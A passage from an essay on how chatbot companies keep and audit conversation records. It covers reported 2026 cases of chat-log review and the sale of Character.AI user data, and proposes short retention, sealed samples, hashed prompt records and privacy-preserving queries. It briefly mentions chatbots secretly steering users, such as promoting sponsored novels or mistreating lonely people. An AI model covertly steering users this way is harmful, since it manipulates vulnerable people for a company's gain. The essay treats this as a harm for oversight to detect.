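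Keeping chats inside the company doesn't guarantee privacy. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that outside contractors had reviewed millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

The company holding the chats may also fail. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its business up for sale, including more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chats included conversations with "therapist" characters about self-harm and eating disorders. The buyer would also get users' profiles and internet addresses, along with the company's risk scores for some users. Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that it did not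 sell personal information for money.

Forty-two attorneys general objected that nothing in the deal limited what the buyer could do with the data or made it honour requests for deletion. Maryland's attorney general said children had "trusted these chatbots with their innermost thoughts and deepest fears", according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. States and a Justice Department official had also asked for an independent privacy ombudsman. The judge encouraged the company to consider appointing one but did not require it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

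On 2 December, the company announced a winning bid of over $32 million for the platform. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it denies selling to a data buyer. It says that the new owner will keep the service running, that users need their chat histories to move with it, and that no data from under-18 accounts will transfer. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

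The company's explanation is reasonable but incomplete, and excluding minors' data removes the worst risk. But another company may soon have what adults told this one. A law requiring Character.AI to keep every chat for five years would have made the archive larger. Deleting all the chats, however, would protect the company as well as its users, because some may be the best evidence in lawsuits over harm to children.

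### Keeping less and locking it away

The simplest way to avoid these dangers is to keep instructions and settings for years and delete most conversations. Instructions take up almost no space. A system prompt of 2,000 words is about 12 kilobytes, so a shop that changed it every day for five years would have about 22 megabytes. Some prompts contain personal data, for example when the software inserts a customer's past purchases. The shop could then keep the template and the rule for filling it in, without the customer's details.

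A record of the chatbot's prompt would expose the instruction to promote ten novels, but it wouldn't show how a chatbot with a harmless prompt had learned to treat lonely people. An authority needs records of some conversations to see that.

Keeping records only briefly limits the damage from a leak or a sale. The shop might keep all chats for three months, then delete them unless an authority or the customer asks it to keep them longer. That is long enough for a customer who becomes suspicious within a few weeks, but not for one who reads a news story about the shop a year later, unless she saved her own copy.

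The company could also keep a small random sample for longer. If the shop had 10 million conversations a year and kept one in a thousand, it would have 10,000. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,300, about eight of those would contain the harm. The sample would be more than large enough for an audit to detect strong steering, but it would rarely help with individual complaints, because a customer who complained late would have only a one in a thousand chance that her conversation had been kept. The few people in the sample also bear all the privacy risk, so the shop should remove their names and contact details.

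Sealed storage can keep staff and buyers away from the records. The company encrypts them and gives part of the key to a court or regulator, so that neither the company nor the key holder outside it can open them alone. The order against OpenAI already required it to keep the saved logs separate from other data. Sealing would not have stopped Character.AI from selling its chats unless the law also barred companies from passing a retained archive to a buyer for other uses.

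A company could keep its system prompts private and still prove later that it hadn't rewritten them. Each time the company changed a prompt, its software would add some random characters, to stop anyone from guessing the text, and calculate a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even a comma. The company would then send the hash to the authority. If an investigation began two years later, the company would hand over the prompt and the random characters, and the authority would calculate the hash again. A different result would mean the text had changed. This method can't expose a second prompt that the company never declared, so an inspector would still need to check what the live system was using.

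Finally, the authority could have the company run queries on its data instead of collecting the data itself. It might ask what share of recommendations in March were for sponsored novels and receive only a percentage. Anthropic similarly gave outside researchers answers without showing them the conversations. Narrow questions can still expose people. Suppose 412 customers in Vienna discussed divorce with a chatbot, and the number excluding one named woman is 411. Anyone who sees both answers knows that she discussed divorce. The system must refuse such questions or add small random errors to its answers. Officials could use test conversations, as they would when sampling, to check that the company ran the query honestly.

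These methods work best together. Lawmakers could require every company with a consumer chatbot to keep its instructions, reward settings, sponsorship deals and experiment results for five years, which would match the AI Office's time limit. They could let companies store full conversations for only a few months, except for a small, sealed sample. This would address most of the privacy objections, because the records kept longest would mainly describe the company's conduct. People in the sample would still face some risk, and small shops would have to rely on their software suppliers to do the logging.

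Logs help detect harm only if someone reads them. The records with no personal data are the easiest to start with. If 5,000 companies had to keep these records and an authority checked a random tenth of the companies each year, spending one working day on each, it would need 500 working days a year, which is the work of a little over two full-time staff.
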